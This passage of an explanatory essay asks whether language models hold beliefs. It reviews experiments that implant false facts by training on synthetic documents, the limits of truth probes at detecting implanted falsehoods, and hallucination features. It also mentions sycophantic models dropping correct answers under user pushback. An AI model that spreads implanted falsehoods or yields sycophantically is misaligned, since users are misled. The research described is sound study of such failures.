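Another approach is to give a model a false belief and see how far it spreads. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false facts, usually in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that another model had written and that treated the fact as true.

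They compared this method with two others. One asserted the false fact in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The other altered specific associations in the model's weights, and mostly failed to produce a coherent belief.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the false fact affected the model's answers on tasks that did not mention it. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Both prompting and document training usually led to answers consistent with the false fact. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law even changed its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

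The researchers challenged the models by telling them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, and by having a second model argue against the false fact over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the false fact, while the models trained on documents usually kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge. Giving a model longer to reason made little difference. In one case, a model wrote that 350°F was the common advice but still answered 450°F.

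Ordinary truth probes usually classified the implanted facts as true and the real facts they replaced as false. This happened even when the facts were implanted by prompting, although the prompted models easily abandoned them. A truth probe alone is therefore a poor test of how firmly a model holds a claim.

Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all five about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model may have believed even the falsehoods that the probes identified. The invented documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected that difference rather than disbelief.

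The gravity example is the hardest case for calling these states beliefs. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when researchers asked it to find the mistake in a text that stated it. People can be inconsistent in this way too, such as when they act on a superstition they know is false. But by the standard of coherence, the inconsistency still makes this state less like a belief than the one about cakes.

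Resistance to argument is also questionable evidence of belief. Beliefs normally respond to evidence, and some of the second model's arguments were good. But the model it argued with had just learned from 40,000 documents that all agreed, and one debater's objections may be weak evidence by comparison.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get a model to treat false facts as true without training a new model for each one. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, placing a marked statement of the fact before each document. They then put new false facts in the same marked place and counted the answers that acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the share of such answers was 9 per cent for the original model, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per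 cent after training on 10,000. But when a user pushed back, this model gave up the facts more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

These results could reflect belief or only more convincing pretense. To help distinguish the two, Sutradhar and Roger translated activations in the middle layers into words. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often when the prompt contained a false fact. In the trained model, they came up no more often for false facts than for true ones. This is evidence against the model having internally marked the fact as false but answered as if it were true. But the fact affects the answers only while it is in the prompt, so the state may be closer to an assumption than to a settled belief.

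### A familiar name and an invented answer

A model can invent an answer even if nobody has implanted a false fact in it. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied what determines whether the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. By default, a group of internal features makes the model more likely to reply that it doesn't know. When the name is familiar, other features suppress this group and the model answers. For example, the model answers "basketball" when asked what sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies that it can't tell when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up.

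When Lindsey and colleagues artificially switched on the features for a known answer, the model replied that Michael Batkin plays chess. These features can also switch on wrongly without interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the default reply, but the model apparently could not recall a paper.

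What the model got wrong depends on what the signal represents. The signal was correct about Karpathy if it means "this name is familiar", but false if it means "the answer is available". Neander's theory seems to support the first reading, because familiarity sets off the signal, while Millikan's supports the second, because letting an answer through helps only if the model has one.

On either reading, the wrong answer does not show that the model already had a false belief about who wrote the paper. The model may have stored nothing about the paper's connection with Karpathy and produced a plausible title only because nothing stopped it from answering. The error would then be about what information the model has, unlike the error in the cake experiment, which is about cakes.

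### Whether the states are about text or the world

The discussion so far has assumed that a language model's states can be about things such as cakes and people. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models meet the main conditions philosophers have placed on representation. On their account, a model's activations carry information about the world, affect its output, support familiar patterns of reasoning, correspond in structure to what they represent, and owe their organisation to a kind of selection.

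An experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick has been cited as evidence of structure. They showed GPT-3 grids containing zeros and a single 1, along with the direction of the 1. After examples of north and east only, GPT-3 could also identify south and west, even when the researchers rotated the grids so that the directions no longer matched their usual places on the page. GPT-3 had learned only from text, but it had picked up how the directions relate to each other.

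A critic can reply that the *words* for directions are related in the same way, so the states may represent only patterns in text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate this worry with a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns to predict the islanders' messages without seeing anything they write about. Bender and Koller say that when an islander describes a new catapult, the octopus can't connect the word to the object.

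Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure about the octopus, but they think training can connect text to the world. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model's weights. Representation does not require a direct causal link. A falling barometer represents a coming storm although neither causes the other, since a drop in air pressure causes both. Internal states that track physics also make it easier to predict the next word of a physics textbook, so training to predict text can favour such states. Many newer models learn from images as well as words, which weakens objections based on a lack of sensory input.

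Wu is not persuaded that statistical learning is enough. A state might respond to where a sentence falls in the distribution of texts without responding to what the sentence is about, and more complicated statistics would not change this.

In the cake experiment, the training documents put the normal baking temperature for cakes at 450°F, which is incorrect. After training, the model's internal state is correct if it is about what the documents say, but wrong if it is about cakes.

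On a functional theory such as Millikan's or Shea's, what a state represents depends on which successes shaped it. If only correct predictions of text shaped it, it is hard to rule out that the state represents text rather than the world. But assistants also learn from people's ratings of how helpful their answers are, and advice about an oven usually helps only if it fits real ovens. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have argued that such training helps connect a model's words to the world. However, people may reward an answer because it sounds right, which would tie the state to human opinion. This is less likely when a model is trained on computer programs that have to run.

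### Davidson and the idea of being wrong

Davidson set a higher standard, holding that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be mistaken. Suppose a woman believes there is a coin in her pocket, empties the pocket and is surprised to find nothing. Davidson thought she could be surprised only if she grasped the difference between what she had believed and how things are. He also thought creatures acquire the idea of objective truth only by interpreting each other's language.

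Language models often reply "You're right, I made a mistake" when a user objects, but this is weak evidence that they meet Davidson's standard. In the sycophancy cases, a model changed its answer after learning only the user's qualifications and opinion. Someone who understands error should distinguish an objection that gives a reason from one that only states disagreement. A better test would have users challenge correct and incorrect answers equally often, sometimes with good reasons and sometimes with none, and check whether the model revises only when it should.

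Some of the evidence from inside the models is more suggestive. In Sutradhar and Roger's original model, words for falsity appeared in the middle layers while it processed false facts. When the model's output relied on such a fact, the output almost always attributed it to a source, which separates what someone has asserted from what is true. Davidson could still say that responding reliably to falsehoods does not amount to grasping what falsehood is, just as a thermostat responds to temperature without grasping what heat is.

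The usual objection to Davidson is that his standard excludes animals and infants. Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment, the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog misses this and barks up the oak. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. Davidson accepted that talking this way is useful but denied that creatures without language literally have beliefs.

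Davidson holds that a creature must have the concept of being wrong to have beliefs, which implies that dogs have none. Most people find this harder to accept than the idea that a dog can be wrong without having that concept. If they are right, we can't use Davidson's standard against language models either. If Davidson is right, models may come closer to having beliefs than dogs do, because they at least use a language with words for truth and error. Bickhard's requirement that a system be able to detect its own errors is less demanding, because a dog that expects to find a cat in an oak can discover that there is none and look elsewhere.

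### One number behind sixteen answers

Interpretationists such as Dennett, with his intentional stance, judge whether a system has beliefs by how well attributing beliefs to it predicts its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this into an experiment in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases of each of three tasks: judging whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting which way the result of a social science experiment would go. They used 16 prompts for each case, some asking for a probability and others asking for a decision or offering a bet.

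If the model has a degree of belief *z* that the patient has the disease, that single number should explain all its answers about the patient. Suppose a prompt says that missing a case is twice as bad as a needless test. A rational agent should then order the test whenever *z* is above one third. Real choices are less exact, so Smolin and Wilder let the probability of ordering the test rise smoothly with *z*. In a simplified version of their formula, with a threshold *τ* and a number *β* for how sharply the model responds to it, the odds of ordering the test are

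[(*z* / (1 − *z*)) / (*τ* / (1 − *τ*))]^*β*

With *τ* at one third and *β* at 3, this gives the following probabilities.

| Degree of belief | Chance of ordering the test |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 11% |
| 0.4 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 96% |

Smolin and Wilder estimated *z*, a single number for each case, from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. When one of the most capable models had chosen differently in two cases, the predictions ranked those cases correctly over 90 per cent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two numbers for each case did not noticeably improve the predictions, as we should expect if a single degree of belief underlies the answers.

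A simple medical risk calculator with adjustable thresholds might pass the kidney part of this test, and few people would say it has beliefs. It is more impressive that a formula fitted to two of the areas also predicted the best models' decisions in the third. Bennett and Dennett found this kind of variety missing in the thermostat.

The result also bears on what Goldstein and Levinstein regard as potentially the most serious objection, that small changes to a prompt can produce very different behaviour. They suggest that each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the model has stable beliefs but does not always express them. Smolin and Wilder found that the wording of a decision affected the most capable models much less. They also found that a model's inferred degree of belief can change considerably while it reasons about a case, so it is sometimes useful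 to attribute beliefs to one run of a model instead of to the model as a whole.

According to dispositional theories, a belief is a pattern of tendencies. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply these theories to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with stored memories, goals and plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent started with the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party. It invited every other resident, asked what activities they would like and worked their replies into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the agent has both the tendencies and the interpretable behaviour that belief and desire require.

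In Schwitzgebel's version of the theory, having a belief includes tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised when the belief turns out to be false. On his view, an agent that behaved and reasoned in the right way but was not conscious would be a borderline case of a believer.

These theories could give a different answer from a search for truth directions. A model might track truth differently for each subject and still behave as if it had one coherent set of beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein would then find no single belief-like representation, but an interpretationist could still say that the model has beliefs. It is too early to say that this has happened, because the best behavioural results come from highly capable models, while the most detailed work on truth directions comes from smaller ones.

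### Beliefs, desires and moral status

Whether a language model has beliefs could affect how we ought to treat it, but belief alone probably doesn't matter much, because a system that had beliefs but no desires would have no aims to frustrate. The evidence that language models have desires is weaker than the evidence that they have beliefs. For example, Smolin and Wilder could predict a model's decisions partly because their prompts often told it what to aim for.

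Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents may already have wellbeing. One leading theory of wellbeing holds that things go well for someone when they get what they want. If the agent in Smallville wants the party to take place, then on this theory it is better off if the party happens. They argue that this holds even if the agent isn't conscious. They don't claim to have proved that language agents have wellbeing, but they think the uncertainty should change how people treat these agents.

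Many philosophers think that only conscious beings can have interests. Peter Singer, for instance, holds that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have them. A schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does not harm it, because the stone cannot feel anything. On this view, cancelling a party would not harm an agent that feels nothing, even if the agent had done a lot of planning for it. Consciousness-first theories go further and deny that such an agent wanted the party at all.

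Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that if intelligent aliens visited Earth, we could know that they had beliefs and desires before we knew whether they were conscious. This supports the claim that belief and desire do not require consciousness. The example's implications for interests are less clear. We would surely hesitate to wreck the aliens' plans, but perhaps only because we would suspect they were conscious.

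The agent in Smallville also shows that interests without consciousness could be strange. Its desire for a party depends on a sentence that someone typed into its description. If an engineer deleted that sentence and every memory of the plan, the agent would no longer have a desire that could be frustrated. Anyone who holds that desires are enough for interests would have to decide whether the deletion harmed the agent or only removed something that could go badly for it.
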